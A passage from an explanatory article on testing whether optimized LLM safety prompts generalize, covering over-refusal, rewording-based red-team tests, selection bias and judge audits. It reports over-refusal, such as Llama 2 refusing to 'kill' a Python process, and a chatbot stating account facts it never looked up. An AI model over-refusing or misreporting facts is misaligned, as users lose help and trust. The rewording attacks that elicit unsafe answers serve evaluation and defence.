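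ProTeGi's prompt missed far fewer attacks, but d′ hardly changed, so the prompt had mostly become stricter. GEPA's prompt was slightly more permissive than the seed. With another model, GPT-4o-mini, GEPA cut missed attacks from 60% to 33% and still passed 90% of harmless inputs, a real improvement in telling the two apart. So optimizers don't always make prompts refuse more when their score includes harmless cases, although a filter's yes-or-no decision may be easier to improve than a chatbot's replies.

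A strict cap can lead to a prompt that blocks many harmless inputs. With a 10% cap, CRISP's prompt for GPT-4o-mini missed only 2% of the same attacks but blocked 42% of harmless inputs. For harmless inputs, CRISP guarantees only that, with high probability, the chosen prompt passes nearly as many as the best of the prompts that met the cap. It sets no limit on the over-blocking rate itself, and Jawad and colleagues leave joint control of both errors as an open problem.

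### When one word triggers the refusal

Repairs to software that calls language models show how over-blocking happens in code. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, gave AI agents real security flaws to fix. In one flaw, the LlamaIndex library passed database queries written by a language model straight to SQLite. An attacker could get the model to write an `ATTACH DATABASE` command, which creates files on the computer.

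One agent's patch searched each query for dangerous keywords and rejected any match. This stopped the attack, but it also rejected harmless queries that contained a name such as "attach." The developers' fix used SQLite's permission system to forbid the action itself, whatever words the query contained.

Ma and colleagues could detect over-blocking because they required every patch to pass tests of both security and normal behaviour. Of 571 failed attempts, 120 (21%) stopped the attack but broke something that used to work. A larger group, 219 (38%), preserved normal behaviour but left the software open to attack.

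A refined prompt can contain an instruction that works like a keyword filter, such as one to refuse questions that mention an overdose. Even without such an instruction, a target model may refuse a question because of a single word. Al Hasan and Biswas report that when Llama 2 was asked how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, it refused to help harm "any living being, including a Python process."

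DDOR finds such words with delta debugging, which programmers use to reduce a crashing input to the part that causes the crash. It splits a refused request into blocks and removes one block at a time. If the model still refuses what remains, DDOR keeps the shorter version and continues. If every removal ends the refusal, it splits the text more finely, down to single words. It stops when removing any one of the remaining words would make the model answer. For "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", the remaining word is "kill." GPT-4o then rewrites only that word, and the request becomes a question about how to terminate the process.

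Zhou and colleagues tested DDOR on requests that six models had wrongly refused. On XSTest, a set of short handwritten requests, the models answered an average of 86% after the repair. On the harder part of OR-Bench, they answered an average of 52%. Rewriting the entire request worked more often there (64%) but changed its meaning more. The researchers also tested DDOR on Aider, a coding assistant running on GPT-5-mini. Aider refused 191 of 482 harmless programming requests, then answered 121 of those (63%) after the repair. Locating the trigger took about 11 model calls per request on XSTest and 18 on OR-Bench.

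DDOR repairs the user's request, not the system prompt, but it could also help refine prompts. A developer could run it on requests that the target model answers under the seed prompt but refuses under the refined one. If the same few words kept turning up in its results, the refined prompt would probably contain an overly broad rule, and the developer could give those words to the optimizer model as feedback.

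### Which harmless examples?

Two-sided scoring keeps a prompt from passing by refusing everything, but the prompt can also overfit to the harmless examples. If all of the pharmacy's look-alikes came from worried parents, the optimizer model could write an exception for parents, and the chatbot might still refuse nurses.

The choice of harmless examples also matters in training. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. After training with about 22,000 general-purpose harmless examples, a version of Llama 3 refused 99.9% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set, which look harmful, up from 16.8% before training. It also refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems.

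The researchers then replaced those examples with just 248, which they made by removing the harmful part of each harmful training request. For instance, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. Refusals fell to 59.2% on the hard look-alikes and 1% on the mathematics problems, although attacks succeeded somewhat more often. The closely matched examples helped far more than the large general set, but the model still refused most look-alikes from another source.

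Training changes a model more than a prompt does, and over-refusal this severe may be rare in prompt optimization. SGASA allows a direct comparison, because Wang and colleagues also trained models on replies written with the guideline and then removed the guideline. After training, Qwen3-8B answered 83.3% of WildJailbreak's harmless look-alikes, down from 96.7%, whereas the guideline alone had lowered the share by half a point. On XSTest, the trained model answered 95.6%, down from 97.2%, so a developer who tested only on XSTest would have missed most of the drop.

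Refusal rates can differ even more than that between benchmarks. Airavata refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless requests but only 1.6% of XSTest's. An average can also hide higher refusal rates for prompts that mention particular groups. On one benchmark in the audit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people.

The harmless labels can also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues had three experts review 150 requests labeled harmless from the hard part of OR-Bench and 150 from its harmful set. The published error rates imply that the experts considered 56 of the 150 "harmless" requests (37%) harmful. One of them asked how to make illegal money look legitimate in financial records. The hard part consists of requests that several strong models refused, so mislabeled requests are probably more common there. An optimizer scored on mislabeled requests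 would be rewarded for making the target model answer them, and some of DDOR's successful repairs on OR-Bench may have made the model answer harmful requests.

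## Do the gains survive a change of wording?

A model is brittle if its behaviour changes a lot when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. For example, it might refuse to explain how to "kill" a Python process but explain how to "terminate" one. Brittleness matters for refined prompts because an optimizer tries many candidates and keeps the one that scores best. If small differences in phrasing change the score a lot, the best candidate may score well because of lucky wording rather than a general rule, and its benefit could disappear when someone edits a sentence.

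The wording can change in two places. Customers phrase the same request in different ways, which the pharmacy can't control. The pharmacy's staff may reword the system prompt, for instance to shorten it. A prompt could work under one change but not the other, and most of the safety evidence is about rewording requests.

### Rigid scoring and apparent brittleness

Early studies found that trivial changes to a prompt can have large effects. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts, such as the capitals, spaces and punctuation around labels like "Passage" and "Answer." They tested ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and gaps reached 76 points with LLaMA-2-13B.

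Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, rephrased the instructions and tested 20 models on 39 tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" made Flan-T5-large 28% worse on average but a larger version of it 46% better.

Developers of optimizers encountered the same problem. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced OPRO, an early optimizer in which a language model reads past prompts with their scores and writes new ones. On school mathematics problems, the target model PaLM 2-L solved 71.8% of the problems when prompted with "Let's think step by step" and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together." It solved 49.4% with an instruction that combined the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step."

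Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this apparent brittleness comes from rigid scoring. On multiple-choice questions, a common method compares the probabilities the model gives to the options instead of letting it write an answer. On open questions, a program may mark an answer wrong unless it is in one exact format.

The study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 differently worded templates. Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% under the rigid scoring method, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across templates. The standard deviation fell to half a point when an LLM judge decided whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one. On mathematics, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave scores about as stable as the judge's, so stable scoring doesn't require a language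 model.

The scoring method probably explains part of the earlier results. Sclar and colleagues scored models by option probabilities or by an exact match with the start of the output, and Mizrahi and colleagues required exact matches on 29 of their 39 tasks. But Hua and colleagues tested newer models, so their results don't show how much of the older models' brittleness was real.

The paper's own human check also found some sensitivity to wording. People graded answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others, even though the averages hardly changed from one template to the next.

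Rigid scoring can also affect what an optimizer learns. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on held-out mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. Some of the improvement came from instructions about the format the scoring program expected, such as exact values instead of decimals. Those instructions would help much less with a scorer that accepted equivalent answers.

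Models' answers may be more sensitive to wording in safety than in science or mathematics, because safety often involves judgments with no agreed answer. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) cites studies in which paraphrases, labels and the order of options strongly affected models' answers to surveys about politics and values.

### The same request in five forms

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, measured this directly for harmful requests. (They are a different group from the developers of DDOR.) They took 370 requests from two public benchmarks, covering physical harm, cyberattacks, fraud and violence, and prepared each one in five forms:

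- the original English wording
- an English paraphrase, which they got by machine-translating the request into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back
- a Chinese translation
- an English sentence with its noun phrases in Chinese
- an indirect or hypothetical question, which a language model wrote

Five models received the same text and system prompt, with their output set to be as little random as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each answer gave useful help with the harm. On a sample of 185 answers, it agreed closely with a person who hadn't seen its verdicts (Cohen's kappa 0.86).

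The first three columns of figures give the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer. The last column comes from a separate test on 250 harmless requests and gives the percentage that a model answered in the original wording but refused in another form.

| Model | Original wording | Worst single form | At least one of five forms | Harmless requests newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
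| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 18.0 |

Most reworded forms changed a model's average only a little. Six of the 20 differences between a reworded form and the original were statistically significant, and in all but one of those the reworded form led to fewer unsafe answers. The exception was GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where 24 answers became unsafe and two became safe.

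But different requests failed in different forms, so the share that failed in at least one form was 1.3 to 2.3 times the share that failed in the original wording. (Zhou and colleagues report a maximum of 2.2, but their rates for GPT-4o give 2.3.) The clearest case is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which failed less often in every reworded form than in the original, yet almost twice as many requests failed in at least one form as failed in the original.

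A request counted as a failure if any of five attempts produced an unsafe answer. More attempts give more chances to fail, so randomness in the answers could have caused some of the increase. To check, the researchers sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Neither model gave a new unsafe answer to any of the 370 requests, even though nearly all of DeepSeek's repeated answers were worded differently. With the four rewordings, 34 requests became unsafe for GPT-4o-mini and 23 for DeepSeek-V3, so the changes in wording almost certainly caused these failures. Companies often run chatbots at more random settings, though, where repetition alone would probably add failures.

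Rewording sometimes changed the request. According to the judge, the indirect questions kept the original intent only 82% of the time, compared with 92% to 94% for the other rewordings. This may partly explain why DeepSeek-V3's failure rate fell from 18.9% to 6.8% on indirect questions. Excluding the rewordings that lost the intent hardly changed the totals. A bigger limitation is that the rewordings are a narrow sample of how people might ask for something, since three of the four came from the same translation software and two of them contained Chinese.

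The researchers also tried scoring the answers with a program that searched for fixed phrases. It labeled fewer than 1% of the answers unsafe and missed most of the failures, so rigid scoring would have hidden the brittleness here instead of exaggerating it. An LLM judge avoids that problem, but Zhang found that the wording of the judge's instructions can also shift its verdicts.

### Rewording the system prompt

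There is much less evidence about rewording the system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote three versions of each safety instruction, such as "Be safety-first when responding" and "Avoid helping with unsafe requests." They combined the three in their analysis, so their results don't isolate the effect of phrasing.

Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Magic Words*, say that optimizers often produce prompts that a slight paraphrase can spoil. They built an optimizer called TARE, which judges each prompt by its worst paraphrase:

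1. A language model writes three paraphrases of the current prompt.
2. TARE tests them on a small batch of cases and finds the one with the most errors.
3. The optimizer model reads those errors and writes an improved version of the current prompt.
4. TARE paraphrases the old and new prompts and keeps the one whose worst paraphrase does better.

Suppose one of the pharmacy's prompts fails on 5% of cases, and its paraphrases fail on 6%, 9% and 20%. Another prompt fails on 7%, and its paraphrases fail on 7%, 8% and 9%. An ordinary optimizer would choose the first prompt, while TARE would choose the second.

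Wan and colleagues compared TARE with TextGrad on four reasoning tasks, using five target models and two optimizer models. TARE's prompts had higher test accuracy in 36 of the 40 comparisons and tied in the other four. This doesn't establish that TextGrad's prompts scored lower because they were brittle. TARE scores nine paraphrases in every round, so its advantage may come partly from extra attempts, which also improved TextGrad's results in the TextReg experiments. The chosen prompts were tested only as written, so the scores don't measure how much accuracy either method's prompts lose when paraphrased. Because the scoring program required an exact match, TARE may also have succeeded partly by finding more reliable ways to specify the answer's format.

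The effect of a small edit to a prompt probably depends on the task. *SAGE* (2026) took the best prompts from several searches and compared their differences in meaning with their differences in accuracy. On FiNER, a financial labeling task, one prompt's accuracy helped predict another's up to a distance in meaning about 3.6 times as great as on two other tasks. A developer who edits a prompt for one of those two tasks has less reason to assume that it will work as before.

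### A margin of safety

A pass or a fail doesn't reveal how close a prompt came to the other result. Tang, Pitis and McIlraith (2026), in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, measure this by comparing two replies written in advance, one that follows the policy and one that violates it:

**M(x) = ln p(good | x) ÷ length of good − ln p(bad | x) ÷ length of bad**

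- x is the system prompt together with the user's request.
- "Good" is the policy-following reply, and "bad" is the violating one.
- p is the probability that the target model gives to that exact reply.
- Length is the number of tokens. Dividing by it matters because a long reply has a low probability simply from having more tokens.

If M is positive, the model favors the good reply on average per token. A small change of wording could reverse that preference if M is close to zero, but is less likely to if M is large and positive.

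Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's chatbot whether it is fine to take 12 tablets of a painkiller whose daily maximum is eight. (The numbers are invented.) The good reply has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −28, or −1.4 per token. The bad reply has eight tokens and a log-probability of −8, or −1.0 per token. The margin is −1.4 − (−1.0) = −0.4, so the model favors the dangerous reply.

The method then tests one instruction at a time. It removes each existing instruction from the full prompt and deletes it permanently if the margin rises by more than 0.2. It also adds each proposed instruction to a version of the prompt that only states the task, and adopts it if the margin rises by more than 0.15.

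| Test | Margin before | Margin after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "Reply as quickly as you can" | −0.4 | 0.3 | Delete it |
| Remove "Never go above the maximum dose" | −0.4 | −1.1 | Keep it |
| Remove "Use a friendly tone" | −0.4 | −0.3 | Keep it |
| Add "Check the dose before you answer" to the bare prompt | −0.5 | −0.1 | Add it |

Finally, the method makes both edits and measures the margin again, because instructions can interact. The edits gained 0.7 and 0.4 separately. Together they raise the margin from −0.4 to 0.6, a gain of 1.0, which is slightly less than the sum of the separate gains, 1.1. The method keeps the new prompt because the gain is at least 0.1.

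Tang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, in five situations. In one, a user asked for the last four digits of a client's Social Security number. An instruction that conveyed urgency did the most harm, and an instruction to protect personal information did the most good. The repair deleted the urgent instruction, added a statement of policy and reinforced the protective instructions. These changes raised the margin by 14.41. If that figure is an average per token, the odds in favor of the good reply rose by a factor of about 1.8 million at each token. This is hard to believe, so the figure may be a total for the whole reply.

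The researchers then tried five similar requests for each situation, with different names, roles or phrasing. The average margin rose in all five situations, but they reran the entire repair for every new request. This suggests that the procedure works repeatedly, but not that a single repaired prompt would handle all the requests.

The margin also covers only the two replies written in advance, and the model could produce a different dangerous one. Most of the good replies in the study were refusals, so the method may favor prompts that make the model refuse too much. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't measure usefulness and could delete instructions that help with the task.

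Their tests could still be useful for a refined prompt. A developer could try both rewording and deleting each rule, and compare how the two changes affect the failure rate. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. If rewording a rule raises the failure rate about as much as deleting it, the benefit came from the rule's particular wording, not its meaning.

### Brittleness and overfitting

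A prompt that nobody has optimized can also be brittle, so brittleness alone isn't evidence of overfitting. Zhou and colleagues did no refinement and still found that rewording exposed new failures in every model they tested. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) likewise describes GPT-4-series models' refusal of planted instructions as unstable under minimal rephrasing. Testing for overfitting requires comparing the refined prompt with its seed to see whether refinement made it more brittle.

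Here are two invented outcomes for the pharmacy, with failure rates on the same fresh questions before and after rewording:

| | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 30% | 34% |
| Refined prompt, first outcome | 7% | 11% |
| Refined prompt, second outcome | 7% | 25% |

In the first outcome, rewording raises both failure rates by four points, so the gain stays at 23 points. The chatbot is somewhat sensitive to wording, but refinement didn't cause that. In the second outcome, the gain shrinks from 23 points to 9, which suggests that the optimizer fitted the prompt to the phrasing of the working questions.

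A brittle system prompt can also generalize well to new cases. OPRO's best-known instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step," came from a search on about 260 training problems. PaLM 2-L solved 80.2% of 1,319 test problems with it, compared with 60.8% with the starting instruction. This was the best test score from that search, but luck can't explain a gain of almost 20 points. The instruction was still brittle, since similar phrases did much worse.

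Such a gain is less likely to last when the company changes its target model. A longer step-by-step instruction that ended "to be sure we have the right answer" scored 13 points below "Let's think step by step" with PaLM 2-L, but about one point above it with text-bison. Sclar and colleagues also found that formats that worked well for one model were only weakly related to those that worked well for another.

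A prompt can also tolerate rewording and still be overfitted. A rule about one painkiller in the pharmacy's refined prompt may work however the customer phrases the question and however the staff phrase the rule, but do nothing for other drugs. A prompt that exploits a judge's bias toward disclaimers could also keep its gains when paraphrased.

Developers should test whether a refined prompt depends on lucky wording by comparing it with its paraphrases on held-out cases. The refined prompt would have an unfair advantage on the selection set, because the search chose it for its score there.

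## How to test whether a refined safety prompt generalizes

The pharmacy's test on 200 fresh questions and the pharmacist's later audit showed that most of the gain was real for questions like those in its customer logs. But the pharmacy didn't know how the prompt would handle other kinds of questions, or whether an employee could have written an equally good prompt in an afternoon. To tell the three positions apart, a test has to vary the cases and the check separately.

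### Splitting the cases

The easiest way to make a held-out set is to shuffle all the cases and put a fifth of them aside, but with safety data this usually leaves near-copies in both the held-out set and the working set. If there are 50 scenarios with 20 wordings each, almost every held-out case will share its scenario with cases in the working set.

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), which trains small safety judges, keeps all answers to a question on the same side of the split between training and test data. Its data contain answers from 16 models to the same questions, so a random split would put one model's answer to a question in the training data and another model's answer in the test data.

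Cases can also resemble each other because they come from the same source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained classifiers to recognize malicious prompts, using 105,000 examples from 18 datasets. The probability that a classifier ranked a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one was 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both training and testing, but 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Ranking errors were about 22 times as common on the unfamiliar source. One reason is that many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could get the right answer by recognizing where a prompt came from.

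Refined prompts will probably lose less than this, because a prompt can encode fewer such shortcuts than a trained classifier can. But if a language model wrote all the harmful cases and all the harmless ones came from customers, an optimizer could still produce a prompt that leads to refusals of requests written in the language model's style. Developers should therefore take both harmful and harmless cases from every source.

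The pharmacy could tune its prompt on painkillers and sleeping pills and hold out blood thinners, or hold out every attack that uses role-play. It should also hold out some new questions about painkillers, because a prompt that handles those but fails on blood thinners has rules that are too narrow. Rewordings, translations and harmless look-alikes of a case should go in the same set as the original.

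### How choosing a prompt inflates its score

The selection set also needs its own cases. In *SkillOpt-Lite*, Shen, Li and Zhang (2026) criticize several optimizers for accepting a rewrite after testing it on the failures that prompted it or on a sample of the training cases. In a pilot with no selection step, they had a coding agent read one batch of logs and then revise a page of task advice. The revised advice did better than a full optimizer's on two benchmarks, but it did worse than the original on spreadsheet tasks, which a selection set would probably have caught.

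However, luck tends to inflate the winning prompt's score on the selection set, as it probably did for the deep-research agent. If k candidates each run on the same m independent cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's true failure rate exceeds its measured rate by more than:

**√( ln(k/δ) / 2m )**

This is the earlier bound on overfitting with the risk δ divided equally among k prompts. For δ = 0.05, it gives these margins:

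| | 24 cases | 300 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, fixed in advance | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Best of 20 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Best of 200 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

A prompt that wins among 20 candidates with no failures in 24 cases could have a true failure rate of 35%. The number of cases matters much more than the number of candidates, k, because k is inside a logarithm.

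The margin is a worst case, and the usual error is smaller. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* estimates the usual error by simulation for the optimizer SkillOpt, which had tried 20 edits on 50 mathematics problems. The simulation randomized the score differences so that no edit was truly better than the original, kept the best of 20, and repeated this 20,000 times. The winner typically scored 6.2 percentage points higher than the original through luck alone. SkillOpt's real winner scored 6.0 points higher on those 50 problems, but only 0.4 points higher on 250 held-out problems.

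Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the same error in GEPA by scoring its prompts on 600 held-out cases. The most relevant runs for safety are those that started from an already good prompt, as most companies would. These are the gains in percentage points on two classification tasks:

| Task | Gain on 16 selection cases | Held-out gain | Gain on 256 selection cases | Held-out gain |
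|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of question | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Bank customers' requests | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The larger selection set gave a much less inflated estimate, but it didn't produce better prompts. Scoring each candidate used more of the budget, so GEPA could try fewer of them. The inflation was up to 1.9 times what Hu and Tang's statistical model predicted, partly because GEPA uses the selection scores to choose parents as well as the final winner. The margins in the first table don't account for that reuse, so they are somewhat too small for GEPA.

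The remedy is to score the starting and final prompts on cases the loop never used, which takes fairly little extra work. Hu and Tang did this with 64 cases in their own loops, which had 16 selection cases. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did no better over whole runs than accepting whatever scored highest.

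A held-out set keeps this advantage only if the developers use it once. If they adjust the prompt after a disappointing result and test again on the same set, they are using it to choose among prompts. Before the test, they should write down which prompt they will test, how they will grade it and what result would count as success. Afterwards, they can move the cases into the working set and collect new ones.

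### How many cases, and how many runs

If a prompt's true failure rate is 1%, the chance that it gets through 300 independent cases without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing no failures in 300 cases therefore rules out rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. For any large test with no failures, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses this arithmetic to argue that safety benchmarks of ordinary size are not worthless. Zero failures on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, limits the failure rate to 0.57%, but a limit of 0.01% would take about 30,000 cases without a failure. Near-copies don't count as separate cases here either, so 300 cases made from 50 scenarios might support a limit of only 6%.

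Comparing two prompts takes even more cases. A developer would need roughly 2,300 cases for each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Fewer would be enough if both prompts tend to fail on the same cases.

Skilled attackers can provide evidence with fewer tests. Kaur imagines a tester who succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack by that tester favors "safe" over "unsafe" as strongly as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure favor a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000. A failed attack would not be evidence of safety if the tester also succeeded against 90% of safe systems.

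The number of runs matters too, because the target model's answers vary from run to run. If a fault appears in 20% of runs, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it, ten runs have an 11% chance and twenty runs have about a 1% chance.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful requests 20 times each on four small open models, at several levels of randomness. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got different verdicts (refusal, partial help or full help) on different runs. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority verdict of the 20 runs 92.5% of the time. The majority verdict is too lenient a standard for safety, though, because a chatbot that recommends an overdose in three of 20 runs would still pass.

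Turning off random sampling doesn't make the results completely repeatable. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts still changed between runs, because the way a server groups requests slightly alters its calculations.

Running 1,000 different cases once each gives a better estimate of the average failure rate than running 100 cases ten times each. Repeated runs are useful for checking whether a particular dangerous request ever gets through, or whether a known fault has been fixed.

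### Block's repair loop

The payments company Block uses repeated runs in this way for Moneybot, the AI assistant in its Cash App. Block's *Autohealing Moneybot* describes a group of AI agents that repair reported faults, often by editing the system prompt. In its main example, a customer asked about wire transfers and then asked whether their account was personal or business. Moneybot replied that it was personal without looking it up.

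1. One agent turns the report into an invented conversation that should trigger the same fault, with an LLM judge to grade the reply. It also writes a second version that asks the question in different words. The result on that version is only advisory.
2. The system runs the conversation ten times. If the fault appears just once, it extends the test to twenty runs. If the fault never appears, it stops and leaves the report for a person.
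3. Another agent writes a fix. Here it was a rule never to state a fact about a customer's account unless a tool or the account data had supplied it.
4. The system runs the conversation again, as many times as before. It accepts the fix only if the results are consistently good and much better than the baseline. Otherwise, the fixing agent tries a different approach, up to a limit.
5. An engineer reviews the change and decides whether to merge it. The test conversation becomes a permanent regression test.

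Block credits the system with more than 40 verified fixes. It also found that over 100 other reported faults no longer occurred, but ten runs are too few to show that a rare fault is gone. A fault that appears in 5% of runs has about a 60% chance of not appearing in any of the ten.

Equal numbers of runs before and after the fix make the comparison fair, but whether ten of each are enough depends on how common the fault was. If it appeared in eight baseline runs and in none after a fix that did nothing, the chance of all eight failures falling in the ten baseline runs is about 1 in 2,800. With three failures instead of eight, the chance is 11%. Trying several fixes makes a false success more likely. If a fault occurs in 20% of runs, the chance that at least one of three useless fixes gets ten clean runs is 29%.

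The loop only tests whether a known fault is gone, so passing it doesn't show that the new rule generalizes. The rule covers every fact about an account, but both test conversations are about the account type. A held-out case could be about a spending limit. The two conversations also don't test for the opposite error, in which Moneybot says it can't see something that it could have looked up. Because the same judge guides the fix and approves it, a fix that exploited a gap in the judge's instructions would pass, and the engineer's review is the only independent check against this.

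### Separate evidence for building and judging

*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing separation between feedback and final testing for software security. To repair a known vulnerability, one agent writes an exploit, a second patches the program to block it, and the first then attacks the patched program. This continues for up to four rounds of attack, and all later patches must block each new exploit that works. The final test uses a separate set of exploits, written by people, that the agents can never access.

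A bug in plexus-utils, a Java library, shows why tests need new attacks. A malicious archive could write files outside the folder meant for its contents. In 2016, the developers stopped the reported attack by checking that each file's path began with the folder's path, such as `/tmp/x/target`. But `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` also begins with those characters, so an attacker could still write to a neighboring folder until the developers fixed the check in 2025.

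P2Patch's attacker found a new way through in 41 of 101 cases after the patch had blocked the original exploit. Some of these may be minor variations, because the system rejects only exact repeats automatically. The held-out exploits give a better measure of the benefit:

| Held-out exploits blocked, on average | One attempt at a patch | P2Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Those that the developers' own fix blocks | 78.1% | 84.7% |
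| Those that the developers' own fix leaves open | 42.1% | 62.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the rounds of attack in the loop. But the accepted patches, which had blocked every exploit used to build them, missed about 13% of the held-out exploits in the first row, so a separate test was still needed.

Human review also caught faults that the automatic tests missed. Two reviewers, who didn't know which model or method had produced each patch, looked for problems such as lost functionality or weakened security code. When GPT-5.6-luna ran the system, they rejected 26 patches that had passed all the automatic tests.

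Prompt developers could copy most of this design. A model would attack the refined prompt and add its successful attacks to the working set, while people who never see that set write the final test. P2Patch also gives no credit for a run that crashes or times out. Prompt developers could similarly exclude replies that the judge failed to grade, instead of counting them as safe. Their results would still be less certain than P2Patch's, because running an exploit shows whether it works, while someone has to judge whether a chatbot's reply is dangerous.

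### Grading the replies

The final test should use a check that played no part in refinement. The SecureForge evaluation used Semgrep for both. Ideally, the new check should also use a different method from the one used in refinement, because two LLM judges may both overrate cautious language. The pharmacy could have a program extract each recommended dose and compare it with a table of maximum doses, so that a polite disclaimer wouldn't affect the result.

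If only a judge can score a test, people have to check its verdicts. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 answers to attempted attacks. One safety judge had marked every answer harmful, but the people agreed with it on only 1,437. Other safety judges tested against these labels did only slightly better than chance on average.

That study left out the answers that the first judge had marked safe, because reading them would have taken too much work. When testing a refined prompt, those are the ones to read, because they include any dangerous answers the judge missed. The number missed depends on the judge. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests judges on human rights violations, three of the four judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. In an audit of 500 answers for *SARSteer* (2025), the judge wrongly flagged 43 safe answers and missed three unsafe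 ones.

An audit can check every reply the judge flags and only a random sample of the rest. Suppose the pharmacy tests its refined prompt on 2,000 new questions and the judge flags 140 replies. A pharmacist reads all 140 and confirms that they are unsafe, then reads a random 200 of the other 1,860 and finds 11 unsafe doses, or 5.5%. At that rate, about 102 of the 1,860 are unsafe. The pharmacist can therefore estimate a total failure rate of about 12%, give or take three percentage points, after reading 340 replies instead of 2,000.

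*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more general way to combine a few human labels with many from a judge. Whatever the method, the seed prompt and the refined prompt need separate audits. In the original example, the judge caught 97% of the seed prompt's dangerous replies. Dividing the refined prompt's measured rate of dangerous replies, 7%, by that figure would give 7.2%, but the real rate was 12%.

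The people who grade replies shouldn't know which prompt produced each reply or what the judge decided. Graders also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains how those mistakes affect estimates of a judge's accuracy. A second pharmacist should therefore grade some of the same replies independently.

### The prompts to compare

The optimized prompt should be compared with a handwritten prompt as well as the seed prompt, because a weak seed makes any optimizer look good. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* ran a handwritten prompt on the same held-out tasks. In a pilot that started from a carefully written prompt, neither of its optimizers improved on it. For a fair comparison, the person writing the pharmacy's prompt should get the same working cases as the optimizer and a reasonable amount of time.

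The developers should also run the optimizer at least three times, since one run may be lucky or unlucky. They should test every prompt on harmful requests and on harmless ones that resemble them, so that they don't mistake more refusals for better judgment. They should reword both the requests and the prompts, and report the results for each kind of rewording separately, because an average could hide a loss that appears only when the wording changes.

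### Results that would count against each position

Here are three invented outcomes of such a test for the pharmacy, each close to what one position predicts. The figures are the refined prompt's failure rates. The seed prompt fails on about 30% of cases in every column.

| | Working cases, original judge | New scenarios, original judge | New scenarios, pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | 0% | 24% | 25% |
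| Generalization | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| A faulty check | 2% | 5% | 24% |

Developers who looked only at the first column couldn't tell these outcomes apart, and the second column alone wouldn't separate the last two. Real results will probably be mixed, as in the original example, but comparing the columns still shows how much of the gain disappears at each step.

All three positions are claims about what usually happens, so testing one chatbot can't show which is right. The test would have to cover a range of safety tasks, with the thresholds fixed in advance.

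The case for expecting overfitting would be much weaker if, on most tasks, refined prompts kept nearly all of their gain when people graded the replies to new scenarios and new types of attack. Good results on new wordings of old scenarios wouldn't be enough, because narrow rules could produce those too.

People who expect generalization would be wrong if most of the gain regularly disappeared on new scenarios, even when humans graded the replies. If the refined prompt only tied with the handwritten one, they could still be right, but the optimizer wouldn't have been worth the effort.

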